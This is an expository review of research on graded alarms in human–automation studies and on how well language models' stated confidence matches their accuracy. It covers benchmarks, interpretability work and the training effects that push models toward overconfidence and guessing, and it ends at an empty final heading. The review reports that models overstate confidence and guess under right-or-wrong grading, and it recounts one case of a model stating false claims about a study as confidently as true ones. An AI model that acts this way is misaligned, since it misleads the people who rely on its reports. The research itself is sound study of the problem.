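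The other half of Wiczorek and Manzey's 60 participants could also check an alert by clicking a button to open a picture with 15 or 16 green marks, which showed for certain whether the container was faulty. People with the binary alarm checked 92% of alerts and acted on only 1% without checking. People with the graded alarm did the same with warnings, but they checked only 37% of red alarms and acted on the other 63% without checking.

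This is roughly the division of labor that Sorkin and colleagues hoped for in 1988. But because three-quarters of the alerts were warnings, the percentages work out to about 54 checks per 100 containers with the graded alarm and 63 with the binary one, a reduction of about one check in seven.

When people could check alerts, they made equally few wrong decisions with either alarm. People with the graded alarm still completed more orders in the second task, whether or not they could check. Oddly, among people who could check, trust in the binary alarm rose slightly during the experiment, while trust in the graded alarm fell. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest this may be because people with the graded alarm mostly checked warnings, so they mostly saw cases where the system was wrong.

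Their check was quick and always conclusive, which checking real gauges and camera images often isn't. Pilots in two experiments by Wickens and Colcombe had to judge the raw evidence themselves. In each experiment, twelve student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. A binary alert turned the display's border red or announced a conflict in a synthesized voice. A three-level version added an amber border or a milder spoken message for uncertain cases.

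The three-level alert brought no general benefit and worsened performance in some respects. In the first experiment, tracking error was about 7% higher than with the binary alert. In the second, pilots detected conflicts less accurately with the three-level alert when tracking was difficult. An amber alert gave pilots almost no information about the chance of a conflict, which may partly explain these results. About half of the aircraft that triggered amber alerts were in real conflicts, but so were slightly more than half of all the aircraft.

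Wickens and Colcombe also found that a lower threshold helped. The pilots' own *d'* was 3.38 in the experiment with the lower threshold and 1.89 in the other, and their tracking was better too. Different pilots took part in the two experiments, and Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of the difference. Although this result favors a lower threshold and Zirk's favored a strict one, both fit the idea that people use a binary alarm well when most of its alerts are true. Conflicts were so common in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments that even the low-threshold alert had a PPV of about 70%, almost the same as that of Zirk's strict alarm. Low thresholds did less well in the four experiments in Colcombe's dissertation, where more false alarms led to worse tracking and memory-task performance, and graded alerts did not make up for it.

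Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested a graded alarm on simulated subway baggage checks and found that it could worsen performance. Participants looked at X-ray images with advice that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The binary version showed "Danger" or "Safe", and the graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. Performance did not differ significantly between the two versions at 70% and 80%. At 90%, people using the graded version had an average sensitivity (*d'*) of 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the system alone, while people using the binary version did about 11% better than the system alone. Only six people were tested at each reliability level, so these results are weak evidence.

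A larger problem is that people make poor use of an automated aid even when its answers come with a measure of certainty. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked participants whether images of random dots contained more blue or more orange. The split was 52% to 48%, which is hard to judge by eye. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer either alone or with an estimate of the strength of the evidence. The researchers compared participants' accuracy with the predictions of seven models of how two judges might combine their opinions.

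In one of the models, the coin flip, a human who disagrees with the aid picks one of the two answers at random. Suppose someone is right 80% of the time alone. The coin flip would make them right 86.5% of the time, and always following the aid would make them right 93% of the time. If their evidence is independent of the aid's, the ideal combination would make them right about 95.5% of the time. Bartlett and McCarley's participants came closest to the two least efficient of the seven models. They did about as well with the plain answer as with the graded one.

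*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports a similar result for an aid with a *d'* of 3 that showed its certainty with each answer. People combined the aid's judgments with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs, probably because they gave the aid too little weight. Stages may therefore help most when operators have no opinion of their own, as in the container experiments without checks.

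### Identification and surveillance tasks

Shurtleff (1991) also tested graded aids on a military task, asking people to identify polygons as friends or foes with an aid that showed the probability of a foe in two, four, six or eight categories. In the harder of two experiments, people with the two-category aid were worse at telling friends from foes. In the easier one, the number of categories made no significant difference to how well people told them apart, though those with eight categories felt more confident. Decisions took longer as the number of categories rose from four to eight. People were also too ready to answer "foe" when the aid put the probability at only about 20%. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the aids with four, six and eight categories, so there is no sign that more than four help people tell friends from foes.

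St. John and Manes (2002) tested a graded aid in a visual search task, in which participants could hold the mouse over a location for a second to see it more clearly. Participants found targets better with this aid than with a binary one. Bartlett and McCarley say the aid had five levels, while Zirk and colleagues say it had six. The experiment did not include a three-level version, so it doesn't show whether having more than three levels was useful.

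A display can also keep a binary alert and show its reliability separately. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) reviews several such experiments. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied a combat identification aid that was always right when it identified a soldier as friendly. Its other response was "unknown", which could mean a friend, an enemy or a neutral person. Telling half of the participants how likely an "unknown" was to be an enemy improved their trust in the aid and their use of it. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) then tested four displays of that probability. People relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the probability with the identification, and when it used a random mesh pattern instead of a pie chart. In a sonar experiment by Fletcher and colleagues (2017), however, rings that showed the likelihood of a target did not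 help people tell targets from noise.

Du and colleagues' own experiment compared three kinds of reliability figure. Sixty participants steered a simulated swarm of drones and looked for people in its photos, with a detector that announced "Danger" when it found someone. They could see only one of the two tasks at a time. Each person used a weaker and a stronger version of the detector. A text on the screen gave one group its overall accuracy, another its hit rate and its rate of correct silence, and the third its predictive values: the PPV and the chance that a silent detector was right. For the weaker detector, these figures were:

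| Figure shown | Values for the weaker detector | Silent trials left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 54% of alerts true, 92% of silences correct | 84% |
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 47% |
| Hit rate and rate of correct silence | 87% and 69% | 38% |

All three groups had equally good detectors, but the group shown predictive values checked far fewer photos when the detector was silent. The group shown hit rates had the lowest combined score on the two tasks. To work out the chance that an alert was real, they would have needed the base rate, which Du and colleagues did not give them. The group shown predictive values did not score significantly higher than the group shown overall accuracy. The type of figure made no significant difference to trust, detection accuracy or how often people acted on an alert without looking.

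Du and colleagues treat 92% as the best share of silent trials to leave unchecked because the detector's silence was correct 92% of the time, which is probability matching again. If every check takes the same time and effort and nothing distinguishes one silent trial from another, the best policy is to check all of them or none. The figures on the screen changed people's behavior in a sensible direction, but 92% is a poor standard for judging how well people did.

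### Practice with feedback

Most participants in these experiments, including the pilots, were students, and a large part of the evidence comes from one research group in Berlin and its simulated chemical plant. Real events were also unusually common, making up about 30% of cases in most of the graded-alarm experiments and about half in those of Wickens and Colcombe. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%. Even without an alarm, people search less well for rare targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of cases containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

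People would also respond differently to the stages if events were rare. At a base rate of 1%, the red light of the four-stage container alarm would have a PPV of 14%. The students Manzey and colleagues tested ignored most alarms at a PPV of 10%, so a red light in such a plant might produce the same cry-wolf effect as an ordinary alarm.

Unlike most operators, the Berlin participants also practiced with feedback before the main task. They used the alarm on 60 or 100 containers and heard a sound after every wrong decision, so they learned the true state of every container. In three of the experiments, the researchers then told them how often the alarm was right, which Zirk and colleagues gave as counts of correct and wrong diagnoses. The practice seems to have worked even without these figures. When Manzey and colleagues asked students to estimate the alarm's hits and errors before revealing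 them, most estimates were close, except at the most extreme PPVs.

Participants had much less preparation in the two experiments with the least encouraging results for graded alarms. Wickens and Colcombe gave pilots three practice blocks of three minutes each and warned them that the alerts could be wrong. Zhou's participants learned the system's overall reliability and practiced on ten images. The lack of practice might explain why the grades didn't help, but so might the fact that participants could see the traffic or the X-ray images for themselves.

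This kind of practice is also harder to provide when events are rare. At a base rate of 1%, a block of 100 containers would include about one faulty container and three red lights.

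## How well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy

The Berlin participants could learn what a red light meant because its positive predictive value (PPV) stayed the same throughout the experiment. To measure the PPV of a model's "90%", researchers need many answers that carry that label and can be checked. Several groups published such measurements in 2026. The results vary widely between models, and each model's results depend on how hard the questions are.

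### Hard and easy questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions, following an analysis plan they had registered in advance. On average the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. (The paper's figures for the separate tests, weighted by the number of questions, average to 81% and 72%, which is the same gap of nine points.)

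That average hides errors in both directions. For the four ordinary question-and-answer tests, the averages over the 11 models were:

| Test | Right answers | Average confidence | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| Reading comprehension | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| Logic puzzles | 59% | 84% | +25 |

Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder.

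A task that is hard for one model can be easy for another. Four of the models solved more than 95% of the logic puzzles, and the other seven solved between 29% and 45%. OpenAI's o3 was right on 97% of the puzzles with an average confidence of 82%. GPT-4o was right on 36% with an average confidence of 86%, so someone choosing between the two by stated confidence would have picked the less accurate model.

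In another test, the models stated their confidence in answers that the researchers supplied, 52% of which were true. A well-calibrated model would average 52% confidence. The average was 54% for o3 but 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.

### A test with known probabilities

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval in which they can calculate the exact chance that an answer is right. With ordinary questions, researchers can see only whether each answer was right, so they need many answers to estimate accuracy. A typical LifeEval question states that an American man has lived to at least 25. The model has to estimate his age at death, then give the probability that the estimate is within 5 years of the truth. The questions vary the person's sex, the minimum age and the margin, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

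The true probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For an estimate *k* and a margin *r*, it is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i \, q_i$$

where *S*ᵢ is the chance that someone of that sex who has reached the minimum age lives to age *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the chance of dying at age *i* after reaching it. For an estimate of 78 with a 5-year margin, the formula adds up the chances of dying at each age from 73 to 83. Here the confidence in an answer is also the probability of an event in the world, which makes LifeEval closer to an alarm than most tests of language models are.

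Five of the models were reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, and six were ordinary chat models. The two groups estimated ages almost equally well. Even the best possible estimates would fall within the margin only 56.8% of the time on average, and both groups came close to that. Their confidence was very different:

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
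| Average true chance of being within the margin | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with the true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidence values that were multiples of 5% | 61% | 91% |

The hard-easy effect appeared here too. With a margin of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true chance was just under 10%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 81%, and the true chance was 92%. Claude Haiku 3 was the worst case. Its overconfidence rose almost exactly as much as difficulty did, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

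Life tables are public, and some models may simply have reproduced them. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, which was also one of the tested models, look for signs of this in the written reasoning. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. Among the answers with no such evidence, reasoning models were still better calibrated than chat models, with a calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.133. However, only 35 to 45 of these answers remain for each of those three models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence, with 692 answers remaining and an error of 0.037.

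The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because some of the chat models are much smaller and older. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested the effect more directly by running GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score was 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one, with accuracy close to 76% throughout. Raising the effort from low to standard may have improved the score, with no further gain at the high setting, but these differences are not much larger than the variation between runs.

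Developers have since replaced all 11 of the models that Michael and colleagues tested.

### The best and worst models

GPT-5 was one of 15 models (counting each effort level separately) that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested on 200 four-option questions. They wrote the questions and keep them private so that no model could have seen them in training. A quarter of the questions involve spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. A quarter require precise calculations, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest are practically unknowable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

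Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier score, 0.103, and the worst score was 0.367. Five models did worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875. That baseline is a little misleading, because those five models answered 55% to 69% of the questions correctly, while a random guesser would get 25% right. Another useful baseline is a flat report, which states the model's overall accuracy *a* as its confidence in every answer and scores *a*(1 − *a*).

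| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score of a flat report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 71% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than the guessing baseline but better than its flat report, so its confidence was of some use. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than both the guessing baseline and its own flat report. Almost all its confidence values were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little to do with whether it was right. It is newer than the Gemini 2.5 models that beat it.

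The human tester, a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, improved on a flat report by 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on a flat report by only 0.040, so its excellent Brier score comes more from getting answers right than from spotting its own errors. One volunteer is too few to show how people in general would do.

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. On the unknowable ones, the better models mostly reported about 25% confidence but were right considerably more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider underconfidence preferable to overconfidence in most uses. However, a reader who checks every doubtful answer will spend time on many that are right, just as an operator whose alarm has a low threshold will spend time on false alarms.

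### The most common values as alarm stages

A Brier score describes a whole set of answers, but a reader sees one number at a time. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, show how often that number is the same one. They gave six models questions on general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and common misconceptions, and asked for confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three favorites made up 78% to 92% of its reports. The single most common value works like the main stage of a warning display:

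| Model | Most common value | Share of answers with this value | Right when it gave this value | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 79% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 76% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 78% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 68% |

Each of these stages has a PPV well below its label. A bigger problem is that the stages add little information. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 78% of such questions right overall and 79% when it states "100". In terms of likelihood ratios, Gemini's "100" multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.1 and GPT-5.2's "95" by about 1.3, whereas the red light in the container plant multiplied the odds of a fault by 16.

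These exact figures may be unreliable because they don't all fit together. If Gemini gave "100" to 68% of its answers and was right on 79% of those and 78% overall, its AUROC could be at most about 0.6, however well its other values were ranked, but the paper reports 0.79. It also reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 75% to 78% of the grade-school mathematics problems, which is implausibly low for models of that generation. The clustering is easier to believe, since Michael and colleagues also found a strong preference for round numbers.

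### Changing the scale

A shorter scale might lose nothing if a model uses only a few values anyway. Dai and Wang tested scales from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the 0–20 scale was best for every model. Their measure of how much available information the confidence captures rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2, from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. The 0–5 scale gave the lowest discrimination throughout.

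The measure is a ratio of meta-*d'* to *d'*, but both quantities are simpler than the standard ones. In the standard method, which Servajean and Servajean use, researchers fit the whole pattern of confidence ratings at once. Dai and Wang instead cut the confidence scale at a single point, 0.9 or 0.95 of the way up, and calculate

$$z(H_2) - z(F_2)$$

where *H*₂ is the share of right answers with confidence above the cut and *F*₂ is the share of wrong answers above it. This is the formula for an alarm's sensitivity, with "right answer" in place of "hostile track". The result can change with the position of the cut, and a new scale can move a model's favorite value from one side of it to the other. Their *d'* for the task also comes from the confidence scores, so their ratio doesn't compare confidence with ability at the task.

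Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Medium on simple two-way judgments and found standard ratios of roughly 0.65 to 0.90, meaning that the models' confidence ratings captured about 65% to 90% of the available information.

Asking for a number from 0 to 20 takes no extra effort, but the evidence that it also improves calibration is modest. On the general knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 0.082 on the longer scale to 0.054 on the 0–20 scale when the bins had equal width, but most of those bins were nearly empty. With an equal number of answers in each bin, the error fell only from 0.051 to 0.048.

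Other scales clearly made the results worse. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, the models didn't spread their answers over the new range, and GPT-5.2's ratio fell to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, about a fifth of Qwen3-30B's values were well outside the range. The models seem to have been partly repeating familiar numbers instead of using the scale as instructed.

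### Figures for more recent models

Developers rarely publish calibration figures with new models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports or model cards for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. The figures for recent models therefore come from outside researchers, who often use small tests.

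Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models from six companies 41 questions about a collection of invented financial documents, three times each. In the "clean" condition, the model could search only the documents that contained the answer. In the "buried" condition, it had to find them among many irrelevant ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced something like a working set of stages:

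| Stated confidence | Clean: answers | Clean: right | Buried: answers | Buried: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 97 | 95% | 81 | 89% |
| 80–89% | 20 | 65% | 26 | 65% |
| 60–79% | 5 | 80% | 5 | 100% |
| Below 60% | 1 | 100% | 6 | 17% |

In the clean condition, a reader who rechecked only the answers with stated confidence below 90% would recheck 26 answers and catch 8 of the 13 mistakes. In the buried condition, they would recheck 37 and catch 14 of 23. The top stage's PPV fell from 95% to 89% when the search became harder, so a PPV measured on tidy documents would have been too high for messy ones.

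In the clean condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reported at least 90% confidence on all 123 answers, with an average of 98.5%, and was right on 83% of them. A reader who rechecked only the answers with stated confidence below 90% would have caught none of its 21 mistakes in that condition and 4 of 26 in the buried condition.

The 123 answers behind these counts cover only 41 questions, two of which Sánchez later judged defective. The automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, so the models were probably somewhat better calibrated than these counts indicate. Across all six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of 80% or more. With a more lenient provisional regrading, that share fell to about half.

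On a much harder test, a model's stated confidence far exceeded its accuracy. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear, flawed or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 62%, but it solved only 9 of them (10%), with computer-checked proofs. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% for every problem.

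The forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems. The model solved 3 of the 61 problems with forecasts below 70%, 3 of the 17 in the seventies and 3 of the 8 in the eighties, but failed on the only one at 90%. The AUROC was 0.714. Problems with forecasts of at least 75% were about three times as likely to be solved as the rest, so a mathematician with limited time would do well to start with those, without relying on the percentages themselves.

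These rates are rough because they rest on only nine successes. The design also exaggerates overconfidence, because a list of problems that a model gives itself more than a 50% chance of solving will include many where it happens to overestimate its chances. The model also forecast its success before it began work, which is different from stating confidence in a finished answer.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models than those in the two studies.

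### Numbers and wording

In ordinary use, a reader is more likely to see "I think" or "probably" than a percentage. A hedge could serve as an alarm stage even if the model used it unusually. If "perhaps" always accompanied claims that the model produced consistently, a reader could learn what it meant. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions to see whether their hedges had consistent meanings of this kind.

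For each sentence in a model's answers, the researchers had the model answer the same question several more times and used another model to count how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. The share of new answers that did not contradict it is a form of sample agreement. To give each hedge a value, they averaged this share over all the sentences containing that hedge.

The values did not carry over well from one task to another. For GPT-5, a hedge's value differed from the agreement of new sentences by an average of 0.11 within the same set of questions and 0.26 on a different set. The differences were smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges all had nearly the same value, so a reader could learn little from which one it used.

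Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from task to task, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between sentences with a hedge and sentences without one. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these models, hedging is closer to a binary alarm than to a graded one, because the choice of hedge matters much less than whether there is one.

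Liu and Cohan compared wording with sample agreement, not with a stated number, so their results do not directly show how often a model says "possibly" while stating 95% confidence. Earlier work gives some reason to expect such mismatches. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues in which stated confidence averaged 94% whether the model's explanation was good or bad, and a 2025 study by Eikema and colleagues that found inconsistent use of hedges.

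Newer models may give verdicts that agree better with their stated confidence. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which looked at models that judge whether a text is faithful to its source, reports better agreement for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro than for their predecessors. However, the verdict and the stated confidence can both be wrong even when they agree.

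A model's tone can also stay the same while its accuracy varies within a single text. Sánchez reports that Fable 5, while helping to prepare the paper, presented accurate tables of results alongside three false claims about how the study worked, with no difference in wording between them. This is one anecdote, but it shows why a single confidence figure for a whole answer can mislead.

### Forecasts of real events

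In forecasting tournaments, it is clear what a confidence figure refers to, because the forecaster gives a probability for a defined event, such as a company delivering a certain number of cars by a certain date. Of the things a language model produces, a forecast is therefore the most similar to a likelihood alarm's output.

AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*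 came to a similar conclusion in July 2026 from a separate benchmark. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20 a bot was in first place in another Metaculus contest and AI agents held five of the top ten places.

Like a Brier score, a tournament score combines calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The total doesn't show how much each contributed, so none of these results measures calibration by itself.

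Metaculus' *FutureEval* notes that most winning bots combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap very high and very low probabilities. Their builders evidently found the models' raw numbers worth correcting.

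## How a model produces a stated confidence, and how training changes it

Developers of forecasting bots correct a model's numbers after the model produces them. Other researchers trace how the numbers arise inside the model, or train models to produce better ones.

A language model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers, called its internal state at that token, and updates the list in dozens of successive layers. In each layer, the state at a token can take in information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. The final layer's state at the last token determines the probabilities for the next token. If a text consists of a question, an answer, a request for a confidence and the word "Confidence:", the number that follows has to come from the state at the colon.

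The model might produce the number by assessing the answer only when it reaches the colon, drawing on the question and answer again. Or it might assess the answer while processing it, store the result, and only retrieve that result at the colon.

### A result stored beside the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these two possibilities in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internal states outsiders can inspect and change. They used trivia questions with answers a few tokens long and focused on the line break directly after the answer. The request for a confidence comes later in the text, so the model's state at the line break cannot depend on it.

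| Intervention | Effect on the stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Push the line-break state toward high or low confidence | It rose or fell |
| Replace the answer's tokens with averages, then restore only the line-break state | It dropped to the lowest level, then partly recovered |
| Copy the line-break state from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one | It fell, although the question and answer stayed the same |
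| Stop the colon from drawing on the question and answer | It changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control test |
| Stop the colon from drawing on the line break | It changed in up to 21% of cases |

The direction of the push was the average state for high-confidence answers minus the average for low-confidence ones. The first three interventions had no comparable effect at the token after the line break. Pushing the state worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon, which is consistent with a result moving from the line break to the colon.

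Kumaran and colleagues conclude that retrieving a stored result is the main route, though perhaps not the only one. The blocking test alone doesn't show that it is the main route, because the number stayed the same in about four cases out of five. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break had no effect, possibly because the information had already spread to the tokens in between. Most of the findings also held in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. But in Magistral, disrupting the line break alone made little difference, because the tokens of the written reasoning also carried the information.

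The stored result is more than a summary of the token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the state at the line break explained 38%. This extra content did not make the stated confidence more accurate than the average token log-probability (AUROC 0.71 compared with 0.75).

### Commitment to an answer

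Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examined what the extra content might be. Each model first answered a question and stated its confidence. In a separate step, which the first step did not mention, the model received its answer again and had to choose between showing it to a user and replying "I don't know".

The test covered eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash. One model counts as two of the eight because it was tested with and without reasoning. Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. For token probabilities in the four non-reasoning models, the difference was close to zero.

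The gap alone proves little, because if a model withholds every answer below a certain confidence, its confidence will perfectly predict whether it answers, however well or badly that confidence matches the truth. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted whether the model answered (median AUROC 0.64), but identified right answers no better than chance (0.49).

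Kumaran interprets the number as mainly reflecting the model's readiness to commit to an answer. But an imperfect estimate of correctness could produce much the same results. If the model's internal estimate for a wrong answer is too high, both the stated confidence and the chance that the model commits to that answer will rise. Kumaran accepts that the number is still a kind of confidence and that it separates right from wrong answers better than chance. On either interpretation, a high number is better evidence that the model will stand by its answer than that the answer is true.

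The internal states showed the same difference. In Gemma 4 31B, a simple classifier that used the state just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. Results for Gemma 3 27B were similar.

During the second step, Kumaran then pushed Gemma 4's internal state toward low stated confidence, after removing any overlap between the direction of the push and the direction for token probabilities. The model withheld more answers. A push toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model withheld only about 15% of its answers to begin with. Kumaran did not try either push in Gemma 3, where the two directions overlapped too much to separate.

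### An accuracy signal that the number mostly leaves out

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for information about accuracy that a model has but does not use in its stated confidence. They studied three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model attempted every question 50 times. They then fitted a linear formula that predicted the share of right answers from the model's internal state before it began to answer. For Qwen, the predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. A second formula predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the question.

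Each formula corresponds to a direction in the space of internal states. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). Moving a state along the accuracy direction therefore barely changes the result of the formula for stated confidence.

The angle between the two directions does not show that the stated number ignores accuracy, because readings along perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together across questions. A nearly perpendicular angle is also unsurprising, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each signal and found them about as far apart as random sets.

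Miao and Ungar then pushed the internal states along a direction for stated confidence, a technique called steering. On math problems, Llama's average confidence was 45% without steering, 86% with a strong upward push and 18% with a strong downward one. To calibrate the models, the researchers chose a push for each question that would bring the stated confidence to the accuracy their formula predicted. Calibration error on math problems fell from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen.

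Those figures compare the average of 50 stated numbers with accuracy over 50 attempts at the same question, and averaging removes much of the noise in a single answer. Steering also adds no information about accuracy, because the accuracy formula already supplies the estimate. A developer with access to the internal states could display that estimate directly.

When a single prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution, the confidence and accuracy directions in Qwen became partly opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning. That explanation needs caution, because the prompt asked for the confidence first and they recorded the states before the model had generated anything, so there was no written reasoning to interfere.

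### Why training can raise confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why this tends to produce well-calibrated probabilities. If a model gave some group of texts too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training pushes them down. The argument doesn't cover a confidence the model writes out, such as "90%", because this stage of training treats it like any other text.

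Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's token probabilities were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

Some of the scores come from people's preferences. Raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If raters prefer assured answers, the language model will learn to sound assured whether or not its answers are right. The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists this among the causes of overconfidence.

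Miao and Ungar's figures are consistent with that explanation. Before steering, the base version of Llama averaged no more than 52% confidence on any set of questions, while the version trained to follow instructions averaged 88%. That training also includes example answers, so preference ratings may not explain the whole difference. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) also cite a contrary finding from a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, in which the stated confidence of models trained on preferences was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

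Other scores come from grading answers as right or wrong. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess is always worth making, even a 1-in-365 guess at someone's birthday. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers who optimize models for such tests teach them to guess.

They propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* with each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points, so a model with an 85% chance of being right would lose half a point on average by answering (0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5).

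Right-or-wrong grading explains why a model guesses, but it is less able to explain why the model states 95% confidence rather than 50%, because the grade does not depend on the stated number. Still, the stated numbers can end up at the top of the scale. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with right-or-wrong rewards on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Afterward, it answered 63% of them correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have had if it had stated 100% every time. On six other sets of questions, its accuracy hardly changed, but its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46, again the value for a constant 100%.

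### Rewarding an accurate number

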